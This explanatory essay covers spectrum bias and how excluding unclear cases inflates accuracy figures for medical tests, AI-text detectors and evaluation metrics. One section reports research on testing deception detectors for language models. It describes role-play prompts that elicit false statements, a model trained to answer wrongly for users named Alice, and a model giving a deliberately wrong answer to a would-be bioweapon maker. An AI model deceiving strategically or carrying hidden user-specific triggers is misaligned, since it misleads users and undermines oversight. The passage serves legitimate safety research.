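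The test correctly classified 315 of the 427 patients with an uncertain diagnosis and missed 30 who had heart failure. This group included 243 of the 722 patients with heart failure. (The paper presents the underlying figure, 33.6%, as the rate of heart failure within the group, but it fits the other counts only as a share of all heart failure patients.) The table compares the sensitivity and specificity calculated from these counts with those for all patients and for patients whose doctor was completely certain and correct.

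| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor completely certain and correct | 92% (96 of 104) | 85% (182 of 213) | 70 |
| All patients with a recorded estimate | 90% | 73% | 24 |
| Doctor uncertain | 88% (213 of 243) | 55% (102 of 184) | 9 |

(The 73% in the middle row differs from the 76% in the first report. Leaving out the 48 patients without an estimate is not enough to explain the gap.)

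The top row shows roughly what a two-gate study would have found if it had recruited patients who obviously had heart failure and patients who obviously did not from the same waiting rooms. Its diagnostic odds ratio is about three times the figure for all patients and eight times the figure for uncertain ones. The eightfold difference is the product of a 1.7-fold change in the sensitivity factor and a 4.7-fold change in the specificity factor. The change in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because the top row has only eight missed cases, but the 30-point change in specificity could not.

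The medical histories of the patients whose diagnosis was uncertain may explain why specificity fell so far. Their average age was 68, compared with 59 among patients the doctors thought unlikely to have heart failure. They were also more likely to have had heart failure before (42% compared with 16%) and about twice as likely to have had a heart attack. A person with a chronically weak heart can become breathless from a lung infection. The cardiologists would count that person as a negative, but the BNP level may well be high.

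Sensitivity stayed high even among the 123 people with heart failure whose doctors had thought it unlikely, with 111 of them (90%) testing positive. Evidently, a disease that is hard to diagnose isn't necessarily mild. Serious heart failure can be hard to recognise in someone who also has asthma, but the heart still releases BNP.

Part of the drop in specificity may come from errors in the reference standard. The two cardiologists initially disagreed about 11% of patients, and probably more often about the difficult ones. But if their errors had included both false positives and false negatives, sensitivity should have fallen too, and it barely changed.

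When the diagnosis is uncertain, the result is only moderately informative. The chance of heart failure in this group was 57% before the test, 72% after a positive result and 23% after a negative one. McCullough and colleagues emphasised that only 7% of the group were wrongly cleared, but that is the 30 missed cases divided by all 427 patients. A doctor interpreting a negative result needs to divide by the 132 patients who tested negative, which gives the 23%.

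First10EM, a website that reviews evidence for emergency physicians, points out that a test can add little when doctors are already nearly certain. When the doctors in this study put the probability of heart failure below 5%, they were right 92% of the time, and when they put it above 95%, they were right 95% of the time. The website also summarizes a later analysis by Schwam (2004), which likewise found BNP less accurate in the uncertain group, and two later reviews of emergency patients. The reviews' pooled specificities, 63% and 53%, were well below the original 76%, while their pooled sensitivities, 95% and 94%, were slightly above the original 90%.

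### The average inflation

CEA and BNP are well-known examples partly because the differences are so large. To find out how much two-gate studies inflate accuracy in general, researchers have collected meta-analyses, each combining many studies of one test. For each test, they divide the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a particular design feature by the ratio in studies without it, then average the results across all the tests. An average of 1 means the feature makes no difference, and an average above 1 means studies with the feature report higher accuracy.

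Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, analyzed 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of tests. Studies that compared diseased people with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). This was the largest effect they reported for any design shortcoming. The next largest, 2.2, was for using one reference standard for people who tested positive and another for people who tested negative.

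Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. They also separated two-gate studies with severe cases and healthy controls from other two-gate studies. Those with severe cases and healthy controls had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies that recruited a single group of patients, but the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. Odds ratios in the other two-gate studies were 1.1 times as high as in single-group studies, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.4.

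The next table converts these ratios into percentages for a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, assuming the inflation affects both equally.

| Inflation of the diagnostic odds ratio | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (lower limit, Rutjes and colleagues) | 76% |
| 1 (none) | 80% |
| 3.0 (estimate, Lijmer and colleagues) | 87% |
| 4.9 (estimate, Rutjes and colleagues) | 90% |
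| 37.3 (upper limit, Rutjes and colleagues) | 96% |

An interval from 0.6 to 37.3 is compatible with no inflation, with the threefold inflation that Lijmer and colleagues found, and with far greater inflation. That is too uncertain to treat 4.9 as an established figure or to conclude that severe cases and healthy controls do no harm. The estimate rests on only five studies of two tests. Inflation was severe for a laboratory test for infection with Gram-negative bacteria and much smaller for CAGE, a short questionnaire about drinking.

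Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives an average of 3.1, which is close to the first estimate alone. The case for a threefold average therefore depends almost entirely on the 1999 study by Lijmer and colleagues, whose interval is probably too narrow. They used a fixed-effects method, while Rutjes and colleagues allowed the effect of a design to differ from one test to another, which they say is more appropriate and explains their wider intervals.

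The effect of the design seems to vary widely. Rutjes and colleagues estimated its variance between meta-analyses at 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, which is a standard deviation of 0.84, or a factor of 2.3. If the average inflation were exactly 3, about two thirds of tests would have an inflation between 1.3 and 7. The variance is a rough estimate, but it suggests that nobody can correct a particular two-gate study by dividing its diagnostic odds ratio by three.

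The threefold figure may also understate the problem for borderline cases, because Lijmer and colleagues compared two-gate studies with studies of clinical populations, which themselves contain many clear-cut patients. In the BNP study, the diagnostic odds ratio was 2.9 times as high in the clear-cut patients as in the full sample, close to the average Lijmer and colleagues found. The ratio in the full sample was in turn 2.8 times as high as in the uncertain patients.

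Rutjes and colleagues found firmer evidence of this second drop than of the first. Studies that recruited patients referred for the test being studied had diagnostic odds ratios half as high as studies that recruited everyone with certain symptoms (a ratio of 0.5, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9). The researchers suspect that doctors don't refer patients who almost certainly have the disease or almost certainly do not. The remaining patients are harder to classify, and they are also the ones who would have the test in practice.

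### Which side suffers more

In the BNP study, nearly all the loss was in specificity. The 23 meta-analyses described in the previous section show a similar pattern. They contained no two-gate studies, because the organisers of such studies set the prevalence themselves by deciding how many cases to include. In the eight meta-analyses where accuracy changed significantly with prevalence, specificity was always lower at higher prevalence, while sensitivity changed significantly in only two. The likely reason is that places where a disease is common, such as specialist clinics, see patients whom other doctors have already filtered, so those without the disease are there because they look as if they have it.

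Specificity can vary widely even among studies that recruit patients suspected of having the disease. In one group of studies of computed tomography for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, prevalence ranged from 25% to 82%. As prevalence rose across that range, the scan's estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%, and its sensitivity rose from 69% to 98%.

However, a broader review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2013), reached the opposite conclusion. It covered research published up to October 2011 and found consistent evidence that two-gate designs and disease severity affect results, with the various sources of bias generally having stronger effects on sensitivity than on specificity. Which measure is affected more presumably depends on the test. A tumour marker will lose sensitivity if early cancers do not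 produce it and specificity if other diseases also raise it, and both are true of CEA.

### A comparison that goes the other way

According to Pavlou and colleagues, researchers still typically use a two-gate design when they first validate deep learning systems that read scans, because it is convenient and makes it easier to establish a reference standard. But this design can leave out conditions that resemble the disease on a scan.

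*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head* found that AI systems looked more accurate against controls with other diseases than against healthy controls, the reverse of what one would expect. Osteonecrosis is the death of bone tissue, here at the top of the thigh bone. The pooled diagnostic odds ratio was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

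Sensitivity was 89% in the first group of studies and 95% in the second. The controls probably do not explain this difference, because sensitivity depends only on the patients who have osteonecrosis. Changing the controls could not alter it if the system and cutoff stayed the same. The two groups of studies must have differed in other ways, such as the severity of the cases, the kind of scan or the quality of the AI system.

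The same weakness affects any comparison between studies, including the presepsin figures and, to some extent, the averages of Lijmer and colleagues. A comparison within one study is more convincing. The Cleveland and BNP studies, for example, each used one test and one cutoff for every patient.

### Stomach cancer markers in 2026

Two-gate studies with extreme groups remain common almost half a century after Ransohoff and Feinstein's warning. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer* (Kim, Morocho and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests that might identify people who should have an endoscopy to look for stomach cancer. Such a test would be most valuable for detecting early cancers. In the United States, about 78% of patients survive five years if the cancer is still localized when doctors find it, compared with 8% if it has spread to distant parts of the body.

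The reviewers assessed 17 accuracy studies and judged the risk of bias in patient selection to be high in eight, unclear in five and low in only four. Almost all of the high ratings were due to two-gate sampling, in which researchers compared healthy volunteers with people who had established, often symptomatic cancer. In one study, the controls were hospital staff attending occupational health checks. Every study used endoscopy with tissue examination as the reference standard, so the standard was not the problem.

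One of the simplest markers is the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell. Its typical value was 1.52 in healthy people, 2.02 in early stomach cancer and 2.83 in late cancer. The AUC was 0.82, and the cutoff was 2.1. A typical patient with late cancer is well above that cutoff, but one with early cancer is just below it and would test negative.

Not every result in the review fits the pattern. In men, a panel that combined CEA with three indices of inflammation and nutrition had an AUC of 0.90 for early cancer but only 0.75 for advanced cancer, while in women the stage made almost no difference. The white-cell ratio had an AUC of 0.82 whether the comparison group was healthy people or patients with precancerous changes in the stomach lining. As with the AI systems for osteonecrosis, different studies may have produced these figures under different conditions, but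 the direction of a spectrum effect still needs checking for each test.

In the review, the kind of marker with the weakest study designs had the highest reported accuracies, and the kind with the strongest designs had the lowest. Two-gate studies dominated the research on inflammation indices and on tumour DNA and RNA in the blood, while most of the prospective studies concerned blood proteins that indicate damage to the stomach lining. These tests measure different things, so the pattern does not prove that design caused the difference. Kim and colleagues advise against comparing the accuracy figures without taking study design into account.

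The most complex model in the review combined several of these markers with age, sex and body mass index. Its AUC was 0.93 in the training data and 0.92 in the validation data, which suggests that it had not merely memorized the training data. But its developers had made both sets by splitting one retrospective sample, so the case mix was much the same in each, and the reviewers found no study that had tested the model prospectively on people without symptoms.

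Sampling cases and controls separately does not have to produce extreme groups. One of the 17 studies took both groups from PLCO, a large American cancer screening trial, and tested blood that the participants had given before anyone was diagnosed. It was the only study whose participants the reviewers considered a good match for the symptom-free adults who would have the test in a screening programme. Whether a two-gate design is a sound first step depends largely on where the two groups come from.

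## What happens when unclear cases are left out

Investigators prefer clear cases partly for convenience, but a better reason is that the reference standard is most reliable for them. Experts readily agree that a patient with a large tumour has cancer, but they often disagree about patients near the dividing line. Even the two cardiologists in the BNP study sometimes disagreed. A researcher who wants trustworthy labels will be tempted to leave the unclear patients out.

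The BNP researchers kept the unclear cases in their study. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) estimate that omitting these 72 would have raised specificity from 76% to about 82%. A researcher could easily have defended omitting them, since they did have a heart condition, though not acute heart failure.

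### Dropped, forced or unanswered

Suppose a study has 1,000 cases, and 200 of them score in the indeterminate band between the rule-out cutoff and the rule-in cutoff. The test is right on 760 of the 800 clear cases (95%). If it had to classify the other 200, it would be right on 120 of them (60%). The researcher can report any of three figures.

| Treatment of the 200 cases | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
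|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the study | 760 of 800 | 95% |
| Forced into a class | 880 of 1,000 | 88% |
| Counted as having no answer | 760 of 1,000 | 76% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 95% is the share of the test's verdicts that are right, and the 76% is the share of all cases that the test correctly resolves. The 88% is an average that matches hardly any individual case, because the chance of a correct verdict is 60% for a case in the band and 95% for a case outside it.

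A researcher can nearly always raise the reported accuracy by widening the band of excluded cases. Suppose the test is right on 85% of the 200 least clear cases among the remaining 800. Excluding those as well raises the reported accuracy to 98% but lowers the share of all cases correctly resolved to 59%.

Leaving out difficult results may explain why studies disagree about the accuracy of bedside ultrasound, which emergency doctors use to look for blood clots in deep veins. Two studies with a combined 146 patients found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third, with 183 patients, found 70% and 89%. Kohn and colleagues point out that the first two recruited whichever patients were convenient and may have excluded ambiguous scans, while the third took consecutive patients and required doctors to call every scan positive or negative. The doctors in the third study may also have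 been less skilled, so exclusion is only a plausible explanation.

### When the labels are wrong

A researcher who keeps the unclear cases has to label them, and some of the labels will be wrong. If the test is right with probability a, the label is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

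A perfect test therefore has a measured accuracy of r. If experts label 70% of the band correctly, the perfect test will seem wrong on the other 30%, and a test that is right on 90% of the band will seem right on 66%.

Label errors can also hide progress. Suppose a developer raises the accuracy of the test in the example from 60% to 90% on the band. Its true accuracy across all 1,000 cases rises from 88% to 94%, but its accuracy measured against the experts' labels rises only from 87% to 89%.

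According to Kohn and colleagues, independent errors are less common. More often, the test misses the same mild cases that the reference standard misses, which makes the test look better than it is. In the extreme case, the original test is wrong on every case that the experts mislabel, plus a few more. It then agrees with the experts on 90% of the band but is right on only 60%.

Both distortions can affect one test at the same time. Researchers studying whooping cough examined 212 patients with fits of coughing and concluded, from bacterial culture, antibody tests and a DNA test (PCR), that 27 had the infection. Culture, the traditional reference standard, had found eight of them. PCR had found ten, including five of those eight. Judged against culture, PCR has a sensitivity of 63% (5/8), but its sensitivity for all 27 infections is 37%. The other five infections that PCR found would count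 as false positives, which lowers its specificity to 98%, although the researchers had good grounds to think it was 100%. So the flawed standard exaggerates the test's sensitivity and also blames it for being right. (Even the 37% is only an estimate, because PCR itself helped to decide who had the infection.)

### A blood test with two cutoffs

Kohn and colleagues recommend reporting intermediate results as a third category with its own likelihood ratio. A recent blood test for Alzheimer's disease does this.

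In May 2025 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The test measures two proteins, pTau217 and β-amyloid 1-42. Their ratio is related to whether the brain contains amyloid plaques, a hallmark of the disease. Doctors otherwise look for plaques with a PET scan or a spinal fluid test. The FDA evaluated a study of 499 samples from people with cognitive impairment. Of those with a positive blood test, 91.7% had plaques according to the scan or spinal fluid test, and 97.3% of those with a negative blood test did not. Just under 20% of the patients had an indeterminate result.

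The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a ratio of 0.00738 or more as positive and one of 0.00370 or less as negative. For ratios in between, the instructions advise doctors to consider further testing.

| Blood test | Amyloid present | Amyloid absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 201 | 18 | 10.7 |
| Indeterminate | 49 | 49 | 0.96 |
| Negative | 5 | 177 | 0.03 |

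An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the probability of amyloid. The test was right for 94% of the patients who got a positive or negative result, but only 76% of all 499 patients got a correct result. Counting all the indeterminate results as positive, or all of them as negative, would give an accuracy of 86%.

Sensitivity and specificity depend heavily on what happens to the 98 indeterminate patients.

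| Indeterminate results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 98% | 91% |
| Treated as positive | 98% | 73% |
| Treated as negative | 79% | 93% |

Dropping the unclear cases gives nearly the best sensitivity and nearly the best specificity in the table, which neither cutoff achieves alone. A reader could not detect the omission from the likelihood ratio for a positive result, which is 10.6 without the band and 10.7 with it. The FDA avoided the problem by publishing the indeterminate share next to the other two percentages.

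Those two percentages depend on how common amyloid is (51% of these patients had it), and the share of indeterminate results depends on the case mix. That share was 20% among patients with a diagnosis of Alzheimer's but 33% (16 of 49) among those with subjective cognitive decline, the mildest of the study's main diagnostic groups. In a separate sample of 240 people with normal cognition, it was 32%. A clinic that sees milder cases should expect a larger share of indeterminate results.

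The choice of reference standard also seems to matter most among indeterminate patients. PET scans established amyloid status in 152 patients, and spinal fluid tests did so in the other 347. Among patients with a positive blood test, 90% had amyloid by PET and 92% by spinal fluid. Among indeterminate patients, 31% (9 of 29) had amyloid by PET and 58% (40 of 69) by spinal fluid. Part of this gap arises because amyloid was less common in the PET group as a whole, and with so few patients, chance could explain the rest. But the gap is also consistent with the two standards using slightly different cutoffs for amyloid.

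An indeterminate band protects patients from small random errors near a cutoff, but not from a shift in all the readings. In December 2025 the manufacturer told laboratories to stop using four lots of the test's cartridges. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Lumipulse G pTau217/BAmyloid 142 Plasma Ratio* (2026), those lots could give falsely high ratios, which put too many patients in the indeterminate and positive zones. A laboratory that tracks its share of indeterminate results might notice such a fault.

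### Human writing polished by AI

People who build detectors of AI-written text have plenty of clear cases, because they can collect human writing from before chatbots existed and generate as much machine writing as they like. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, used 300 texts of each kind to set the cutoffs of 12 detectors. Most of the detectors then classified 70 to 88% of these texts correctly and flagged 1 to 8% of the human ones as AI-written.

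Saha and Feizi next had five language models polish the human texts, with instructions ranging from "extremely minor" changes to major ones, which produced about 14,700 polished versions. GLTR, an older detector, had flagged 7% of the original texts. It flagged 41% after GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes, and 27% when the instruction was to change only 1% of the words.

Heavier polishing often made little difference to how many texts a detector flagged. A detector based on the RoBERTa-large model flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the polisher had to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it had to change 75%.

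The highest rates need some caution because a model told to change little may not comply. After extremely minor polishing by Llama-2-7B, a small and old model, the commercial detectors ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of the texts. Saha and Feizi discarded versions whose meaning differed too much from the original. In the part of the experiment that used verbal instructions, their counts imply that they discarded 38% of Llama-2's versions and only 4% of GPT-4o's. Llama-2 was evidently rewriting more than GPT-4o, and the detectors may have been responding to the heavier rewriting.

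Whether a flag on a polished text is an error depends on the rule the detector is meant to enforce. If a university bans all use of AI, GLTR's 41% flag rate on these texts is a sensitivity, and the detector misses the other 59%. If the university bans only text that an AI composed, the same 41% is a false-positive rate. Someone has to decide which uses of AI to ban, and a better reference standard would not help, because the researchers have both versions of every text and can see exactly what the model changed.

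A detector's results on human text and AI-generated text may not indicate how it treats human text polished by AI, because editing and generation affect style differently. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found this difference in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, using 273,420 edited versions of about 1,000 human texts. AI-generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that its word use is more even. AI editing increased variety only slightly and reduced entropy. Its main effect was to lower the share of content words, a feature that does little to distinguish generated text from human text.

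A classifier that used 14 such features had an AUC of 0.97 for telling human from generated text and 0.80 for telling human from edited text.

Edited text can still be detected. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a detector that estimates how much an AI has edited a text. When Shan and colleagues tried it, the better of its two versions had an AUC of 0.97 for telling human from edited text. That score may be slightly too high, because the editing instructions in the experiment came from the EditLens paper. The same version was worse than the simple classifier at telling edited from generated text, with an AUC of 0.85 against the classifier's 0.98.

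*MixDetect* (2026) goes further and scores every word, so a reader can tell light editing throughout a text from a heavy rewrite of one paragraph. Someone must still decide how much editing is too much, but a graded score lets them choose the cutoff.

General-purpose language models used as detectors can have the same problem. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o correctly classified 99% of unpolished human articles, but only 87% of human articles that Llama-3 70B had polished at a 25% setting. Claude 4 Sonnet's performance fell by almost 50% on articles that Llama-3 had polished.

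Developers sometimes leave out a category that is hard for the test even though its true labels are certain. The developers of Pangram 4, a 2026 version of a commercial AI-text detector, report that it finds over 99% of AI text and flags only 0.004% of human text, but their evaluation excludes mathematical prompts. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took proofs from papers written before ChatGPT and had AI models write replacements using the rest of each paper. Pangram 4 flagged 32% of the replacements written by five frontier models when it was given text extracted from PDFs.

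The cutoff caused much of this loss, as it did for the triage chatbots. When Huang and colleagues reset it to flag 0.1% of human passages, Pangram 4 found 66% of the AI proofs. (They had only 3,000 human passages, so the new cutoff depended on three of those passages.) Their own detector, trained on images of mathematical writing, found 92%. Many AI proofs could therefore be detected, but the headline figure did not cover mathematical proofs.

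### Lies with uncertain labels

A lie detector for language models examines a model's answers or internal activity for signs of deception. Its most important use would be to catch strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They usually get them by putting a model in a situation where it says something plainly false, such as contradicting a fact in its instructions. Even then, they can't be certain that the model intended to deceive anyone.

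MASK, a published test of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent. The President asks about a security breach that only the agent knows of. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK would score as dishonest. The reply also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Perhaps Gemini wasn't deceiving anyone, just as an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't deceiving the audience.

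Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. All except Gemma, the smallest, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Asked what job a prompt's author probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that asking about realism encourages suspicion, so the answers do not prove that a model doubted the scenario while going along with it.

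A prompt may also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. By contrast, inviting a model to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK character. If Gemini had accepted that it was Qwen, it was sincere when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

Other false answers may be closer to a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be trying to mislead her. In another case, a user who claimed to be building a biological weapon asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses and demanded a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to refuse within the format, but they say it may have wanted to deceive the user and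 been unable to keep the deception secret.

These doubts are more damaging than ordinary spectrum bias because the advanced cases in a two-gate study of cancer are at least cases of cancer, whereas a role-played lie may not be strategic deception at all. If it isn't, a detector's sensitivity to role-played lies could be no evidence of its sensitivity to strategic deception. Detectors built on staged lies may still work on real ones, as Smith and colleagues accept, but nobody can check this without real lies to test them on.

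Researchers disagree about what to use as a label instead. Kretschmar and colleagues define a lie as any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. This makes examples easier to produce, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes. Another option is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and label the answer deceptive if the reasoning contains a stated intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025 but incomplete, because it labels a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention.

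Labelling transcripts as deceptive only when the plan is written out would have the same effect as judging PCR against culture. Suppose 100 transcripts are deceptive, 60 of them with the plan written out, and another 100 are honest. A detector flags 57 of the 60 written plans, 12 of the 40 unwritten ones and none of the honest transcripts. Its true sensitivity is 69% and its specificity is 100%. Measured against the written-plan labels, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 91%, because the 12 unwritten deceptions it caught count as false alarms. A detector that only recognised talk of deception would also do well on these labels.

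Smith and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from research on animals. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, or because it wants its owner to believe that it needs to go out. If it keeps whining in the same way at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the first explanation is more likely. Researchers can similarly vary what they tell a model about its listener and check whether its false statements change too. This should produce better labels, but each behaviour needs careful work, and researchers may have to adapt a scenario for each model because models interpret the same prompt differently.

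## How a wide range of quality raises the measured accuracy of AI metrics and judges

Researchers usually validate an automatic metric by having people rate the outputs of a set of AI systems, then calculating the correlation between those ratings and the metric's scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. If the set includes a few terrible systems, the correlation can be high even when the metric is nearly useless for comparing the good ones. A wide range of quality therefore has much the same effect as deliberately recruiting extreme cases in a two-gate study.

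Psychologists call the reverse of this effect restriction of range. An entrance exam may predict grades well across everyone who applies to a university but poorly among the students it admits, because those students all did well in the exam.

### Two formulas

Suppose that a metric's scores have a correlation of r with true quality in one set of systems. In a second set, quality varies less, and its standard deviation is only a fraction u of what it was in the first. The correlation in the second set is then

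ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.90 and u is one third, the correlation falls to 0.57. The ratio r²/(1 − r²) divides the variance in the metric's scores that true quality explains by the variance that it does not. Narrowing the range of quality multiplies the explained variance by u², which is one ninth here, and leaves the unexplained variance unchanged. The ratio therefore falls from 4.26 to 0.47, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.57.

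| Spread of quality compared with the first set | Metric that starts at 0.90 | Metric that starts at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Two thirds | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| One third | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| One fifth | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The formula assumes that scores rise in a straight line with quality and that the scatter around the line is the same for good and bad systems. It also assumes that selection for the second set depended on quality or on something unrelated to the metric's errors. Under these assumptions, a narrower range always brings the correlation closer to zero. If the correlation rises instead, either at least one assumption is wrong or the set is so small that chance produced the rise.

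AUC has a similar formula. Suppose that a judge's score helps to tell faulty answers from sound ones, and that each extra point multiplies the odds that an answer is faulty by e^b. If the scores are normally distributed among both the faulty and the sound answers, with the same standard deviation s, then

AUC = Φ(bs/√2)

With b equal to 2, each point multiplies the odds by 7.4. The AUC is 0.92 if s is 1 and 0.76 if s is 0.5. Under these assumptions the average scores of the two groups differ by bs², so halving s cuts the gap from 2 points to half a point but only halves the scatter within each group. A one-point difference in score changes the odds by the same factor in both samples, but fewer pairs of answers in the second sample differ by a full point.

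The assumption that b stays the same is the most likely to fail. If the answers in the narrower sample have subtler faults, each point of the score may be less informative, and the AUC will then fall further than the formula predicts.

### Translation

BLEU, a metric from 2002, scores a machine translation by counting the word sequences it shares with a human translation of the same text. The Conference on Machine Translation runs an annual contest that compares BLEU and other metrics with human ratings. In 2019 the organisers ranked the translation systems by human rating, then recalculated the correlations between metric scores and human ratings as they removed the lowest-ranked systems. With only the top four systems left, the correlations fell towards zero or below it for seven of 18 language pairs. This seemed to mean that metrics stop working once translations are good.

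Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, doubted that explanation. A correlation across only four systems is almost uninformative. If the scores and ratings were normally distributed and independent, every value from −1 to 1 would be equally likely. In the German–English contest, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was −1 across the top four systems but 1 across those ranked second to fifth.

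To separate the effect of quality from that of sample size, Mathur and colleagues kept the number of systems constant and moved along the ranking from worst to best. They found no consistent trend in the correlations. They suggested that correlations are low wherever the systems are close in quality, because some of the differences in human rating may be due to chance.

They then removed outliers, systems far better or worse than the rest. For each language pair, they took the median human rating, measured how far a typical system was from it, and discarded any system more than about two and a half times that distance away, after a standard adjustment. They used only the human ratings to identify outliers because when a system has a high metric score and a low human rating, the score may be wrong, and a fair test has to include the metric's mistakes.

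Twelve language pairs had outliers. Removing the outliers lowered BLEU's correlation in ten pairs and raised it in two. The table gives some of the results for BLEU and for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original text instead of with a human translation.

| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
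| English–Finnish | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

The fall for English–Kazakh is BLEU's largest. BLEU's median fall across the twelve pairs was only about 0.04, so outliers did not usually account for most of its apparent accuracy. They sometimes did account for most of YiSi-2's. In the English–German contest, one very bad system produced nearly all of YiSi-2's correlation with human ratings, and its scores for the other systems had no relationship to those ratings.

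Outliers can also hide differences between metrics. Across all 22 English–German systems, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 and YiSi-1, a newer metric, had one of 0.99. With two outliers removed, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.92. A researcher who saw only the results for all 22 systems would have had almost no reason to switch from BLEU to YiSi-1.

Removing outliers raised the correlation for Gujarati–English because most metrics had scored one of the worst systems too highly. The range formula does not account for this because it assumes the same scatter everywhere, and here the largest error was at the extreme. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, since that hides a metric's failure to recognize a terrible system.

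The English–Kazakh results offer a rough test of the formula. Every metric scored the same systems, so u should be the same for all of them. Calculated from the published correlations, u is 0.44 for BLEU, 0.52 for chrF, which compares sequences of characters, and 0.24 for TER, which counts the edits needed to reach the human translation. Some disagreement is expected with only nine systems left after the outliers were removed, but the formula evidently predicts only the direction and rough size of a fall in correlation, and is too crude to correct a published correlation.

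### Summaries

People who study automatic summaries ran into the same problem. The metric ROUGE counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. By 2013, Rankel and colleagues had noticed that ROUGE agreed less with human ratings when they looked only at the best systems. Those systems came from contests held years earlier, but Bhandari, Gour and colleagues repeated the test on 25 recent systems in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020). Crowd workers read each system's summaries of 100 news articles and marked which facts from a reference summary each one contained.

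Across all 25 systems, the metrics' correlations with human ratings fell as the researchers kept fewer of the top systems, and some became negative. The results differed within each type of system. Among the 11 extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article, ROUGE's correlations rose as the set shrank. Among the 14 abstractive systems, which write their own sentences, the version of ROUGE that counts two-word phrases stayed highly correlated with human ratings however few systems remained.

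These exceptions deserve some weight because someone developing an abstractive system will mostly compare it with other abstractive systems. But Bhandari and colleagues had too few systems to run significance tests, and the smallest subsets have the same weakness as the four-system correlations in translation.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat the previous best by 0.5 points of ROUGE. But systems in the datasets used to validate ROUGE could be 5 or 10 points apart, so they recalculated each metric's agreement with human ratings using only pairs of systems with similar scores.

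They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.42 means 71% of pairs are in the right order. The table converts each tau this way. BERTScore is a metric that uses a language model to compare meanings, and REALSumm is the collection of 25 systems from the 2020 study.

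| Metric and dataset | All pairs | Pairs with close scores |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 (89% right) | 0.42 (71% right) |
| ROUGE, SummEval | 0.45 (73% right) | 0.08 (54% right) |
| ROUGE, REALSumm | 0.73 (87% right) | 0.0 (50% right) |

For ROUGE, "close" means within 0.5 points, the size of a typical published improvement. On this evidence, an improvement of that size is almost no indication of whether people would prefer the new system's summaries.

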